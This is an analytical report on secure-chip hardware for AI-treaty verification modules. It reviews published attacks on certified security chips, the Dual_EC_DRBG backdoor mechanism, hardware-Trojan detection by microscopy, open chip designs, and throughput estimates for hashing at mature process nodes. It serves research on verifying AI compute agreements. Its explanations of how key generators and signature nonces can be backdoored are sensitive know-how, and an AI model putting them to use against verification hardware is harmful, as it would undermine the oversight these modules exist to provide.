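OpenTitan is the closest existing counterpart to an open treaty chip, and the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC has attacked it in the laboratory. The institute worked with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton on engineering samples and production chips. It measured side channels, injected faults with lasers and electromagnetic pulses, and located important circuits by the faint light that switching transistors emit. It targeted the main processor, the memories, the AES and hashing engines, and the unit that does arithmetic for signatures, according to its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*.

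The evaluation led to "several hardening measures", according to lowRISC's *Fraunhofer AISEC joins OpenTitan coalition as an official security testing partner* (2026). Neither organisation has named the weaknesses behind those measures, said which circuits changed or published a score for any attack. The laboratory's EAL7 certificate covers its site, not the chip. Outsiders can tell that experts attacked OpenTitan with good equipment and that the partners fixed some things afterwards, but not how hard the current chip is to break.

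The OpenTitan project has published its test programs, so other laboratories can repeat the measurements on their own copies of the chip. lowRISC's *OpenTitan's physical security testing framework* presents the programs as a common method for outside laboratories and certification bodies. For rival states this could be more useful than a certificate, because each side could run the same tests itself and compare results.

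### Code or process node?

The table collects the eight cases. A dash means that no certificate is known here.

| Public since | Product | Certificate | Where the flaw was | What the attack took | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Infineon SLE66 | EAL5+ | physical protection | about six months, specialised laboratory | newer chip family |
| 2017 | Infineon RSA library (ROCA) | EAL5+, FIPS 140-2 | generation of primes | up to about $44,000 of computing | new library, new keys |
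| 2019 | Atmel AT90SC (Minerva) | FIPS 140-2 | signature code | about 2,100 timed signatures | new library or card |
| 2019 | STMicroelectronics TPM (TPM-Fail) | EAL4+ | signature code | under 40,000 timed signatures | firmware update |
| 2020–2022 | Microchip ATECC | – | rewritable memory | laser laboratory | revised built-in program, then broken again |
| 2021 | NXP P5x | Common Criteria, last in 2015 | signature code | ten hours with the device | newer chip families |
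| 2024 | Infineon library (EUCLEAK) | up to EAL6+, AVA_VAN.5 | signature code | minutes with the device, about €10,000 of equipment | longer mask |
| 2026 | TROPIC01 | – | start-up code and a hardware barrier | laser equipment over €30,000 | new silicon |

Five of the eight flaws were in cryptographic code or arithmetic. The other three involved physical protection, memory or start-up code. Nobody has shown that a different node would have prevented any of the eight. The node may have contributed to the hardware flaws, since wide wires are easier to probe and a memory cell's sensitivity to light depends on how it is made.

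EUCLEAK comes closest to a controlled comparison of process nodes. The chips with Infineon's library come in four families, at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. Roche completed the full attack at 90 nm and found strong signs of the same weakness in two newer products, a secure element called Optiga Trust M and a TPM. He suspects that the 28 nm chip is also vulnerable but did not test it. Moving to a smaller node did not remove the flaw because Infineon reused the code. TPM-Fail provides similar evidence, as a dedicated security chip and firmware on Intel's much larger chips shared a mistake.

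Certification records also include some node information that makers leave out of their catalogues. Roche places Infineon's older SLB 9665 and 9670 TPMs in the 90 nm family and the current SLB 9672 in the 40 nm family, although his later slides label the SLB 9672's family 40/65 nm. So at least one major TPM maker uses mature nodes. Roche also says that 40 nm is now the most common node for smart cards, and that makers sell hardware that can look outdated because evaluations are slow.

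Judging by the count, a treaty module's few thousand lines of signature code probably need more scrutiny than the choice between 90 and 40 nm. A flaw in code shared by all modules is also more dangerous, because a flaw like ROCA exposes every module at once, while a laser attack has to be repeated on each one.

### Breaks that nobody publishes

These eight cases are not a representative sample of successful attacks, because researchers choose chips they can buy and attacks they can afford. Timing a signature takes a computer, while opening and probing a chip can take a machine worth several hundred thousand euros. Published work therefore probably overstates the share of code flaws, and a well-funded state laboratory might have found far more physical attacks.

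Attacks also depend on access. Roche could work out Infineon's library because the Feitian card contained a similar chip and let him load keys he already knew. Passports are harder targets, and he notes that a small company struggles to attack products that matter to governments, even for a demonstration. The lack of a published EUCLEAK attack on a passport is therefore weak evidence that passports are safe.

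Confidentiality agreements keep some vulnerabilities secret. Tropic Square's *Auditable by design* reports that engineers at Trezor found a vulnerability in another maker's secure chip but could not disclose it or consult outside experts because they had signed such an agreement. Tropic Square sells an open alternative and has an interest in telling the story, but these agreements are normal in the industry. Evaluation laboratories also keep their findings confidential, so if a chip fails and the maker repairs it before certification, the public sees only the certificate.

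The known flaws also went unnoticed for a long time. ROCA became public at least five years after the code came into use, and EUCLEAK after 14 years. If a module that entered service in 2028 contained a similar mistake, outside researchers might not report it until between 2033 and 2042. A host state that found it earlier would have reason to keep it secret, and the signatures it forged would pass verification.

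## Does the record hold when the manufacturer is distrusted?

Every defence and certificate described above depends on the chip maker being honest. Banks can accept that because they choose their suppliers and can sue them. A treaty party might have to rely on a chip whose maker answers to a rival government. In 2020, journalists revealed that the American and West German intelligence services had for decades secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. The services could read much of what those customers encrypted.

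### What a bank fears and what a treaty party fears

A bank trusts the chip maker and worries about whoever is holding the card, but a treaty party has to worry about the host state, the maker and the maker's government, some of whom may be working together. If a company in the host state made the module, the host might be able to defeat it with the company's help instead of attacking the chip with a laser.

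| | Bank card | Treaty verification module |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the maker | the bank | both parties, or each side for itself |
| Who holds the device | the customer | the host state |
| Who might attack it | thieves, dishonest customers | the host state, the maker, the maker's government |
| What one success is worth | usually one account | a hidden AI programme, or the host's trade secrets |
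| Time to attack | until someone reports the card | years |
| Remedy after a failure | refund, new card, lawsuit | a diplomatic dispute, perhaps the end of the treaty |

The host state also has reason to worry, because the module copies users' questions and the model's answers, and a maliciously built one could pass customer data to the other side. Since the other side fears forged records, each has reason to reject a manufacturer loyal to the other.

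Banks also tend to find out when their chips fail, because money goes missing. But if a host state signs a false record with a stolen key, the signature is valid and nobody suffers a loss that would prompt an investigation.

The maker's incentives also differ between bank cards and treaties. The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang writes on his blog, bunnie studios, that a flawed bank card chip may cost a cardholder the contents of an account, but may cost the chip maker tens of millions of dollars in recalls, replacements and damages. The maker therefore has good reason to build a sound chip and little reason to publish its design. Under a treaty, a government that gained from a weak chip could cover the maker's losses or order it to keep quiet.

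### What the certificates take for granted

Common Criteria auditors visit the sites where a chip is designed and made to check the controls meant to stop outsiders and disloyal employees from stealing or altering the design. The maker runs these controls, so they don't protect against the maker itself. The threats listed in the standard profile for card chips, such as probing and induced malfunction, all come from someone attacking the finished product. The evaluation laboratory tests samples that the maker supplies, so a dishonest maker could send clean samples and ship something else.

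Keys are another weak point, because chip makers commonly load a unique key into each chip in the factory, along with a certificate showing that the chip is genuine. Anyone with a copy of the key can imitate the chip in software. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2015 suggested that British and American intelligence services had stolen SIM card keys from Gemalto, then the largest maker of SIM cards. Gemalto concluded that the services had probably attacked it in 2010 and 2011, but denied that they had taken keys on a massive scale. A treaty module could avoid the problem by generating its own key pair after installation, while inspectors from both sides watched and recorded the public key.

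The module's secrecy would then depend on its random number generator, which is an easy place to hide a weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American standards. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, is a random number generator with two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. From its current secret number s it computes sQ, and outputs most of the first coordinate. The first coordinate of sP becomes the next secret number. Outsiders cannot feasibly find a number e for which P = eQ, but whoever chose the points could have started from e. That person can work out sQ from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing part, and then compute

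e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

which gives the next secret number and every output after it.

An elliptic-curve signature needs a secret nonce, and anyone who learns one nonce can calculate the private key. If the nonces came from such a generator, a module could produce valid signatures and pass statistical tests for randomness while the maker's government calculated its signing key. Publishing the design would not have exposed the trick, because the points P and Q were already public. The designers would also have had to show how they chose them.

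Cryptographers suspected for years that the other standard, the cipher DES, had a backdoor, because its designers did not explain how they had picked its substitution tables. The tables turned out to strengthen the cipher against an attack that academics published only around 1990, although its short key was a real weakness. Aarne and Petrie want designers from states that distrust each other to justify each choice to one another, which would make a weakness much harder to hide.

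The scoring of attacks also fits a treaty badly, partly because it rewards secrecy. Huang thinks secrecy makes sense for military hardware when a short delay to the enemy matters, access to the hardware is already controlled, and the owner would rather delete the secrets than lose them. A treaty module meets the last two conditions, but a delay of a few weeks or months helps little against a host state that will have the module for years.

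The scores measure how much effort an attack takes, but not what the attacker stands to gain. A chip that protects bus tickets and a chip that protects an arms agreement need the same 31 points for the highest grade, even if a state would spend a large budget to break the second.

### Inspecting a chip that resists inspection

An inspector and an attacker both want to see the circuit, put it into a known state and read out what it contains, so a feature that helps one tends to help the other.

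A scan chain connects a chip's storage cells into one long register, so a tester can load any state, run the circuit for a clock cycle and read the result. This speeds up testing after manufacture, but Henkes, Reith and colleagues, in *Evaluating an open-source hardware approach from HDL to GDS*, point out that it can also give an attacker the keys. A maker can blow fuses to cut off access, but inspectors then lose it too. In experiments on a small factory-made chip and a reprogrammable one, the team located the chain's storage cells optically. They report that an attacker who knows the locations can read the cells even with test access disabled. Inspectors could at least run their tests before the module creates its keys and then watch the fuses being blown.

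An active shield and a scattered layout hinder inspection less, provided that inspectors may destroy some of the chips and have the layout file, the drawing that the factory works from. They can grind away the back of the chip, where there is no shield, and compare every gate with the file. A scattered layout hides which gates belong to the AES engine, but inspectors don't need to know that to make the comparison.

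*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether comparing chips with their design files can reveal hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes a factory might make to a chip. The test used four chips that Moos had designed, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so one team altered the design files instead, until each chip differed from its file in ten places. The other team did not know what to look for or where, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

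The searchers milled and etched each chip from the back until they reached the layer with the logic cells, the small standard blocks that make up a circuit. They took several thousand electron microscope images and aligned them with the file. Software searched for added cells by looking for electrical contacts where the file had only filler, which does nothing. It searched for replaced cells by comparing each cell with others of the same type. The false alarms in the table come from both searches.

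| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined, mm² | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time, hours | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28 nm chip. If the 24 replaced cells had been equally hard to find, the chance of all three misses falling on that chip would be

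C(6,3) / C(24,3) = 20 / 2,024 ≈ 1 per cent

so luck is an unlikely explanation. This is the best experimental evidence that an older node makes a chip easier to check. But there was only one chip per node, and image quality varied. On the 28 nm chip, a speck of dust or a hair could cover a whole row of cells, and Ruhr University Bochum expects better results from a clean room and a microscope built for imaging chips.

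All 18 replaced cells at 40 nm and above were found, but the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range). That would be tolerable if a Trojan needed several cells. At that rate, if misses are independent, all five cells of a five-cell Trojan would escape detection about once in 13,000 attempts.

The method is also fast enough for a treaty. A module chip of 25 square millimetres would take about 13 days of microscope time at the 65 nm chip's pace and 52 days at the 40 nm chip's. The pace did not vary consistently with the node, so it probably depended more on how the team used the microscope.

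A bigger limit is that the team compared the cells but not the wiring above them, so it would have missed a Trojan that only rerouted wires. The images could also miss a Trojan made by changing only the dopants, the impurities that make a transistor work. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers built one without adding gates or changing the layout. Researchers in Japan showed in 2014 that a different electron microscope technique can reveal dopant changes, but inspectors would have to add it to every examination.

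Inspection also destroys the chip, so inspectors can only check a sample. One good examination can find a change to the masks, because every chip made from them carries it, but a random sample will probably miss a single module swapped on the way to the data centre. Huang suggests checks that leave the chip intact, such as feeding its circuits random data and comparing the answers with a simulation of the published design. Inspectors could also raise the clock speed until a circuit fails. Extra circuitry slows the signals it taps, so a block that fails at a much lower speed than its design predicts should be examined further. Huang acknowledges that these checks can't rule out a backdoor, but they make one harder to hide.

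### How far down open designs reach

An outsider needs a chip's design to check the chip against it, and most makers keep their designs secret. Even a published design leaves more than one step to check, because engineers write the logic as source code, software turns the code into a layout, and a factory turns the layout into a chip. Puschner and colleagues checked the last step. Baker and colleagues list checking the whole chain, from a scan of the chip back to its source code, as an open research problem.

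OpenTitan publishes source code for its digital logic, so anyone can study how the chip handles a key. An independent laboratory has also attacked the finished product. But the manufacturer supplies the flash memory and analogue sensors, and the public files contain simplified stand-ins for them, so an outsider can't reproduce the layout of the chip on sale.

HEP, a research project funded by the German government, went further by designing a small security processor and having it made at 130 nm by IHP, a public research institute in Frankfurt (Oder) with its own chip line. OpenROAD's *Driving an open-source based vision for a resilient supply chain* reports that the team sent three versions to the factory in 2023 and that two produced working chips. The first version covered 11.5 square millimetres, of which 10.2 were working memory and 1.3 the processor with its extensions. The second,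 which had an AES engine protected by masking, covered 13.7 square millimetres.

The team used open-source layout software, which anyone can inspect for code that inserts a Trojan into the layout, whereas commercial software often has to be taken on trust. The open-source tools also turn source code into a layout without manual work, so a second state could in principle check this middle step in the chain by running the same tools on the same code and comparing the layouts.

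For HEP, Henkes and colleagues still needed proprietary tools to insert the scan chain and check the layout against the factory's rules, and the factory used its own software to fill empty areas with metal. The first versions also relied on IHP's confidential process data, though IHP has since released an open version. The chip's target clock speed was only 25 MHz, mainly because a software bug forced the team to switch off the step that chooses gate sizes.

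More seriously, the chip itself has no permanent memory and no trustworthy random number generator, because the team found no suitable open designs. It therefore can't keep a signing key when the power goes off or safely make a new one. In a statement published by RISC-V, the organisation behind the open processor architecture that HEP used, the project says its partners are working on both components. The masked AES engine had passed leakage tests on a reprogrammable chip, but the team had not yet tested the manufactured version.

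Factories keep more secret on newer nodes. Huang was advising Cramium, a start-up that planned an open secure element at 22 nm. Cramium intended to publish the source code of the cryptographic circuits and of one of the two processors, but its agreements with the factory prevented it from publishing the mask shapes. The second processor and the circuits for USB and for measuring voltages were also to stay closed. Huang worried most about the interconnect, which carries data between the other parts, because Cramium planned to generate it with a commercial tool whose output outsiders could not inspect. Cramium wanted proven commercial parts because the first chips would cost more than $20 million, which a fatal bug would waste.

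Huang notes that designers could already publish a chip down to the masks at 90 to 180 nm, through a programme that Google ran with the company eFabless. He preferred 22 nm for commercial reasons. A fully open chip on an older process would need a much larger area to hold enough memory. He imagines it costing $200, compared with $5 for a 22 nm chip, and nearly all customers choosing the cheaper one. That price difference matters less under a treaty. A million modules at $200 would cost $200 million, and the extra $195 per module is less than a thousandth of the price of a $300,000 AI server. One of Huang's readers objected that trust matters more than performance in a secure element, which is probably true for a treaty module.

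GlobalPlatform launched Pavona, an open collection of security chip designs, in May 2026. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), it has twelve founding members, including Meta, Qualcomm and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, and includes post-quantum cryptography. GlobalPlatform describes the designs as ready for certification, so they are not yet certified. TSMC made the integrated version at 3 nm, so Pavona is evidence about openness, not about mature nodes. None of the founding members appears to be based in mainland China, and rival states would probably want a project in which both have a say.

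Winbond of Taiwan, one of the members, makes separate, security-certified flash chips that it says work with logic from any manufacturing process. They could help designers on older nodes, for example by supplying the permanent memory that HEP's 130 nm design lacks. The processor and the flash chip would have to encrypt everything that passed between them, and the processor would still need somewhere to keep the key.

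An open design also can't prove that a particular chip follows it. Huang points out that after a chip leaves the factory, someone can replace it with a different one in the same package before it reaches the customer.

### Chinese chips with European certificates

If each side made its own module, both would need the skill to design a secure chip. Chinese companies have had such chips tested in Europe under the same rules as Infineon's and NXP's. In July 2025 Spain's official gazette, BOE (2025), published an EAL6+ certificate for the THD89, a secure microcontroller. Tongxin Microelectronics of Beijing makes the chip, which is suitable for bank cards, identity cards and passports, according to the certification report by Spain's certification body, Centro Criptológico Nacional. CEC Huada, also of Beijing, holds a Dutch certificate for its CIU98M50 chip, at EAL6 with one added requirement,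 according to sec-certs. TrustCB's *Certification Report Secure Chip CIU9872B_01 V1.1 with IC Dedicated Software V1.0* covers another Huada chip, tested by a laboratory in Delft.

All three chips were therefore tested against attackers with high attack potential. Their certificates are open to the same doubts as Infineon's, and they are evidence of design skill, not of any particular process node. American companies can also design such hardware, as IBM's HSMs and Google's part in OpenTitan show.

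How Tongxin got its certificate may be even more relevant to a treaty. An evaluation at this level requires the maker to give the laboratory design documents and source code, and the certification body is part of Spain's intelligence service. Applus+, the laboratory that tested an earlier Tongxin chip at EAL5+, says its evaluation took seven months and the certification body then reviewed the evidence. So a Chinese company let specialists in a NATO country examine a chip's design because it wanted to sell the chip abroad. A state might be less willing to do this with a module that protects its own secrets.

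Governments show little sign of relying on each other's certificates at this level. China does not belong to the worldwide arrangement for recognising Common Criteria certificates, which generally covers only the lowest assurance levels. A smaller agreement among European countries has covered the higher levels. A treaty would have to create its own acceptance process, but could use the existing laboratories for testing.

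### Who should make the chip?

Researchers who have written about AI agreements disagree mainly about whether any inspection can justify trust in a chip that the other side made.

Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial security chips are good enough. Their proposal, the flexHEG, is a small processor inside a protective enclosure that checks whether an AI chip follows agreed rules. They argue that commercial developers plan for weaker attackers and hurry to release products, and that buyers can't judge how secure those products are. Security functions also tend to be built into a larger proprietary chip, so other manufacturers can't copy them separately. Petrie and Aarne (2025) make third-party checks a design requirement in an earlier part of the series, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, and warn that auditors would find it harder to verify code on a proprietary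 chip than on a dedicated one.

Aarne and Petrie would still begin with existing technology, as a quick interim standard that is better than nothing. For the long term, they distinguish logic from enclosures. Reviewers can check logic after the fact, partly with mathematical proofs, so an existing open design might be enough. Physical protection is harder to verify, and the states might have to develop a new enclosure together.

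States that can't work together could each supply a chip to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. This protects well against forgery and less well against leaks. If each chip has an independent 10 per cent chance of containing a backdoor that the host can use, the host can forge a record only if both do:

0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent

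A leak needs only one bad chip. With the same 10 per cent chance that either chip secretly sends out data, the risk of a leak is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent

The 1 per cent figure also depends on the chips having no flaws in common. Chips from two makers that used the same signature library would both have its flaws, as the many products with Infineon's library did.

The chips' comparison circuit needs protection as well. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. They estimate that duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 per cent of the AI chip's price to 10 per cent. They also consider letting each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would then want an enclosure that the other couldn't get through. They reject this for the processor, because its maker could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to restrict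 the other side's computers.

Baker and colleagues would use several kinds of check that back one another up. They count untrusted suppliers among the severe problems for checks inside AI chips, although such checks could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. For network taps, they propose separate devices that designers could optimise for security and both sides would vet. They also want small computing clusters that the parties can physically guard together. The problems they leave open include producing open-source designs that many experts have reviewed and reliably matching a scanned chip with its source code. The 2023 experiment is a promising start on the matching problem, but it covered only the cells, not the wiring or the source code.

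In Cankaya's threat model, a party never trusts a digital chip made outside its own country, even after an inspection. He points to nuclear arms control, where researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and, by his account, managed only extremely minimal chips. He proposes that each side make its own simple devices and that both inspect only passive parts such as fibre splitters, which are little more than fused glass.

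His design lets the host use a device it doesn't trust. The verifier's device hashes the traffic and sends out the hashes as light. A splitter gives the host an identical copy, which the host compares with hashes it computes from its own data. If they match, the device has added nothing to the message. The host then converts the light into an electrical signal and back at a time of its choosing, which removes anything hidden in the shape or timing of the light. A second splitter returns a copy of the new light signal to the verifier's device, which checks that the host changed nothing. The device could still leak one bit with each deliberate error, so the parties would have to agree on a limit for errors and investigate if the device exceeded it.

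The check works for hashes because anyone with the data gets the same answer, but it doesn't work for elliptic-curve signatures because the host can't tell whether the nonce is random or a disguised message. A module that signed its own hashes would need a signature scheme with only one valid signature per message, such as RSA with fixed padding, or the host would have to accept some risk of a leak.

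Cankaya's approach relies less on inspecting chips and more on guarding buildings. A chip the verifier made at home still sits in the host's data centre, so the system depends on the guards, cameras and inspections mentioned earlier. The rule against foreign chips rests on a cautious assumption that nobody has tested in practice.

Another argument is that security should aim to reveal tampering rather than prevent it perfectly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, separates commercial, non-state and state attackers and proposes the standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN nuclear watchdog, whose inspectors rely on seals and cameras to reveal tampering. Petrie and Aarne agree that this is enough for verifying past behaviour. But a seal shows only whether someone opened the module after the inspectors closed it. If the manufacturer had already weakened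 the random number generator, the records could be forged without breaking the seal. Tamper evidence therefore addresses distrust of the host state but not of the manufacturer.

Mature nodes matter most if each side makes its own chips. Both China and the United States have factories that work at 40 to 130 nm, and IHP, a public research institute, runs a 130 nm process. A state with no factory would have to rely on chips from others. If the two blocs duplicated the module, such a state could trust the result as long as it believed, as Aarne and Petrie put it, that the blocs would not collude.

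## How fast could a treaty verification module at 40 to 130 nm be?

If each side made its own module on a mature node, the module would still have to keep up with the data centre it monitors. According to Petrie and Aarne, the network cards that connect AI accelerators (the processors that train and run AI models) now handle up to 800 gigabits a second. That is 100 gigabytes a second, more than three million times what the 40 nm NXP card can hash. But the module has several jobs, and not all of them involve that much data:

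- Signing digests and vouching for the module's own software takes a few signatures a second, which card chips already manage.
- Hashing or encrypting everything on a fast link takes a purpose-built chip with many engines running in parallel.
- Re-running AI computations to check them takes something close to an AI accelerator, or a way to let an untrusted accelerator do the work.

### Signing and attestation

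The number of signatures doesn't have to grow with the traffic, because a module can combine all the digests from one second into a single digest and sign only that. The NXP card makes about 30 P-256 signatures a second, or about 18 with RSA-2048. RSA with fixed padding also prevents the chip from hiding a message in the signature. Attestation, in which the module signs a statement about the software it is running, takes one more signature each time an inspector requests it.

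A designer could therefore pair a certified card chip with a separate hashing chip that sends it a 32-byte digest every second. The two chips would have to share an enclosure or authenticate their messages to each other. Otherwise the host could replace the digest on the circuit board with its own and get a genuine signature on it.

### Hashing and encrypting 800 gigabits a second

The speed of a cryptographic chip is the product of three numbers:

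throughput = bits per cycle × clock rate × parallel units

Suppose the clock runs at 200 MHz. A simple SHA-256 core needs 64 cycles, one for each round of the function, to process a block of 512 bits:

(512 / 64) bits per cycle × 200 million cycles per second = 1.6 Gb/s

SHA3-256, a newer hash function, takes in 1,088 bits at a time and has only 24 rounds, so a core at the same clock reaches about 9.1 Gb/s. AES can go faster if each round has its own circuit and the blocks move through the circuits as on an assembly line. Once this pipeline is full, it outputs a 128-bit block every cycle, or 25.6 Gb/s. The pipeline can stay full because fast encryption normally uses AES in counter mode, which encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on and XORs the results with the data, so no block has to wait for the one before it.

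The area follows from the size of each unit. A SHA-256 core typically needs about 20,000 gate equivalents and a SHA3-256 core about 50,000. Satoh (2007), in *High-speed Parallelized Hardware Implementation of GCM*, puts an AES engine at about 144,000, including the circuit that detects changes to the encrypted data. With 5 square micrometres per gate equivalent at 130 nm and 0.7 at 40 nm, an 800 Gb/s link needs:

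| Engine | Gb/s per unit | Units | Area at 130 nm | Area at 40 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 core | 1.6 | 500 | 50 mm² | 7 mm² |
| SHA3-256 core | 9.1 | 89 | 22 mm² | 3 mm² |
| Pipelined AES engine | 25.6 | 32 | 23 mm² | 3 mm² |

These areas could be off by a factor of two. Satoh, Morioka and colleagues at IBM in Tokyo fitted an AES circuit of 5,400 gates into 0.052 square millimetres at 110 nm, which is nearly 10 square micrometres per gate on a slightly newer process. But even 100 square millimetres is an ordinary size for a chip, and smaller than Intel's 130 nm Pentium 4.

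Clock speed matters just as much. The Pentium 4 ran at 3 GHz, but a state that wanted to inspect every step of the design might have to accept a much slower chip. ETH Zurich laid out Basilisk, a processor that runs Linux, using only open-source tools. IHP made it on its 130 nm line, and it runs at 62 MHz at its normal voltage. At that speed, the link would need 285 SHA3-256 cores, covering about 71 square millimetres.

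### Published chips and designs

Satoh's design has four AES engines side by side, which together process 512 bits a cycle. The smaller version reached 102 Gb/s at 130 nm with 600,000 gates, so its clock ran at 200 MHz. A second version, with the S-box built from larger and faster logic, reached 162 Gb/s at about 316 MHz with 979,000 gates. Eight copies of the smaller version would exceed 800 Gb/s.

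The hard part was the authentication. AES-GCM, the encryption method that Satoh implemented, produces a tag that reveals any change to the data. For each encrypted block A, the circuit XORs the block into a running value X and multiplies the result by a secret constant H:

new X = (old X ⊕ A) × H

Every step needs the previous result, so four engines would have to queue for one multiplier. Satoh avoided the queue by rearranging the formula. For eight blocks the final value is

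A₁H⁸ ⊕ A₂H⁷ ⊕ A₃H⁶ ⊕ A₄H⁵ ⊕ A₅H⁴ ⊕ A₆H³ ⊕ A₇H² ⊕ A₈H

which equals

(A₁H⁴ ⊕ A₅)H⁴ ⊕ (A₂H⁴ ⊕ A₆)H³ ⊕ (A₃H⁴ ⊕ A₇)H² ⊕ (A₄H⁴ ⊕ A₈)H

Each bracket contains every fourth block, so four multipliers can work at once, and the circuit adds their results only at the end. Adding more engines does not lengthen the circuit's slowest path, so speed grows almost in proportion to size.

Nobody manufactured this chip. Satoh's figures come from synthesis, in which software translates a design into gates and estimates their delays, here with assumed wire lengths. The figures also exclude the time needed to start and finish each message. Satoh's paper from the previous year, *High-speed hardware architectures for authenticated encryption mode GCM*, used the same method and reports 42.7 Gb/s for a single engine with 297,000 gates at 130 nm. For the older 180 nm node, *Area-throughput trade-offs for fully pipelined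 30 to 70 Gbits/s AES processors* (Hodjat and Verbauwhede, 2006) reports speeds that imply clocks of roughly 230 to 550 MHz.

Speed estimates from synthesis can be too high or too low. Designers of a 173,000-gate AES processor predicted 1.82 Gb/s at 180 nm from synthesis, but a chip with the same gate count on the same process, evidently the same design, later ran at 2.29 Gb/s in the laboratory.

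The best measurement for AES on a mature node comes from Intel, whose engineers reported a 45 nm engine in 2011 that encrypted 53 Gb/s with a 128-bit key, covered 0.052 square millimetres and drew 125 milliwatts. Sixteen of them would handle an 800 Gb/s link in less than one square millimetre, using about 2 watts. Intel's process was faster than the ones card makers use, and the engine did not compute an authentication tag. In *AES-Based Security Coprocessor IC in 0.18-μm CMOS*, Hwang, Tiri and colleagues (2006) measured 3.84 Gb/s on an unpipelined engine that computes one round per cycle.

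Around 2010, university teams comparing candidates for the SHA-3 hash standard estimated that Keccak, which won, could run at about 21 Gb/s at 180 nm and 43 Gb/s at 90 nm, with 50,000 to 56,000 gate equivalents. At the 90 nm speed, 19 cores would be enough for the link instead of 89.

| Design | Node | Gb/s | Size | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES, Hwang and colleagues | 180 nm | 3.84 | – | measured |
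| AES, Hodjat and Verbauwhede | 180 nm | 30–70 | – | design study |
| Keccak core | 180 nm | 21 | 56,000 gates | simulated |
| AES-GCM, one engine, *High-speed hardware architectures* | 130 nm | 42.7 | 297,000 gates | synthesis |
| AES-GCM, four engines, Satoh | 130 nm | 102–162 | 600,000–979,000 gates | synthesis |
| Keccak core | 90 nm | 43 | 50,000 gates | simulated |
| AES, Intel | 45 nm | 53 | 0.052 mm² | measured |

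A newer node would make each engine only a few times faster. CAST, a company that sells circuit designs, quotes 166.4 Gb/s at 28 nm for an AES-GCM engine of 330,000 gates. This is 3.9 times the speed of Satoh's single engine, which has about the same number of gates and also finishes one block per cycle. The gain comes entirely from the clock, which runs at 1.3 GHz instead of 333 MHz. At 7 nm, CAST's engine is only another 31 per cent faster. A designer at 130 nm can match the 28 nm speed by using about four times as many engines, which takes up more silicon area but needs no new technology.

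### The Bitcoin chips of 2013

The most convincing evidence for SHA-256 on a mature node comes from Bitcoin mining chips, which people bought to make money. Miners try different numbers in the data describing a new block of transactions until its digest falls below a set target. With the usual shortcuts, each attempt takes two SHA-256 block computations. In 2013 the Chinese company ASICMiner sold a 130 nm chip that did only this, and its competitor Avalon used a 110 nm process.

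ASICMiner also sold its chip singly on a USB stick called the Block Erupter, which made about 333 million attempts a second:

333 million × 2 × 512 bits ≈ 341 Gb/s

The Bitcoin-mining USB stick drew about 2.5 watts. Three such chips could do enough SHA-256 for an 800 Gb/s link, and at the same energy per bit the hashing would take about 6 watts. This is much stronger evidence than a synthesis estimate, because the chips worked in customers' homes and the Bitcoin network rejected any wrong answer.

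Mining is still an easier task for a chip than treaty verification. A mining chip generates nearly all of its input by counting, so it has to take in hardly any data. Its attempts are independent, so the designer can build a pipeline for SHA-256 much like the one for AES. A miner can also run the chip close to its limits, because a wrong result only wastes an attempt. In a treaty module, one wrong bit would make an honest record look false, so the module would need wider safety margins and probably duplicate cores that check each other. Duplicating the 500 SHA-256 cores at 130 nm would double their area to about 100 square millimetres.

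### Dividing one stream among many cores

SHA-256 processes a file in order, because each block's computation starts from the result of the previous block. Five hundred cores can't split the work of computing one long file's hash, and no rearrangement like Satoh's exists for SHA-256. To use all the cores, the module has to cut the stream into pieces, hash them separately and then combine the digests.

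The usual method is a hash tree. The module joins the digests in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until one digest is left. That last digest, the root, depends on every bit of the data and is the only one the module has to sign. With 4,096-byte pieces, 800 Gb/s is about 24.4 million pieces a second, so a tree covering one second of data has 25 levels.

An inspector can later check any one piece without seeing the others. The host supplies the piece and one neighbouring digest for each of the 25 levels (25 × 32 = 800 bytes of digests), and the inspector recomputes the root. Cankaya suggests that network taps sign such roots, so that the host can't drop individual digests on their way to the other side.

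The extra hashing adds little work. A 4,096-byte piece fills 64 blocks and needs one more for padding, and joining two digests takes two blocks. The module therefore hashes 67 blocks for every 64 blocks of data and needs 524 SHA-256 cores instead of 500.

Storage is the larger cost. Data arrives much faster than a single core can hash it, so each core needs room for the piece it is working on and for the next one:

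500 × 2 × 4,096 bytes ≈ 4.1 megabytes

A working-memory cell takes about 2.4 square micrometres at 130 nm and 0.3 at 40 nm, so the buffer's cells alone would cover about 79 square millimetres at 130 nm or 10 at 40 nm. At either node the buffer would be larger than the cores it feeds. The 89 SHA3-256 cores need only about 0.7 megabytes of buffer, or 14 square millimetres at 130 nm. Smaller pieces would also shrink the buffer, but 1,024-byte pieces would raise the extra hashing from 5 to 19 per cent. Cankaya lists the amount of data per hash as an open question and notes that the parties would have to agree on a fixed rule.

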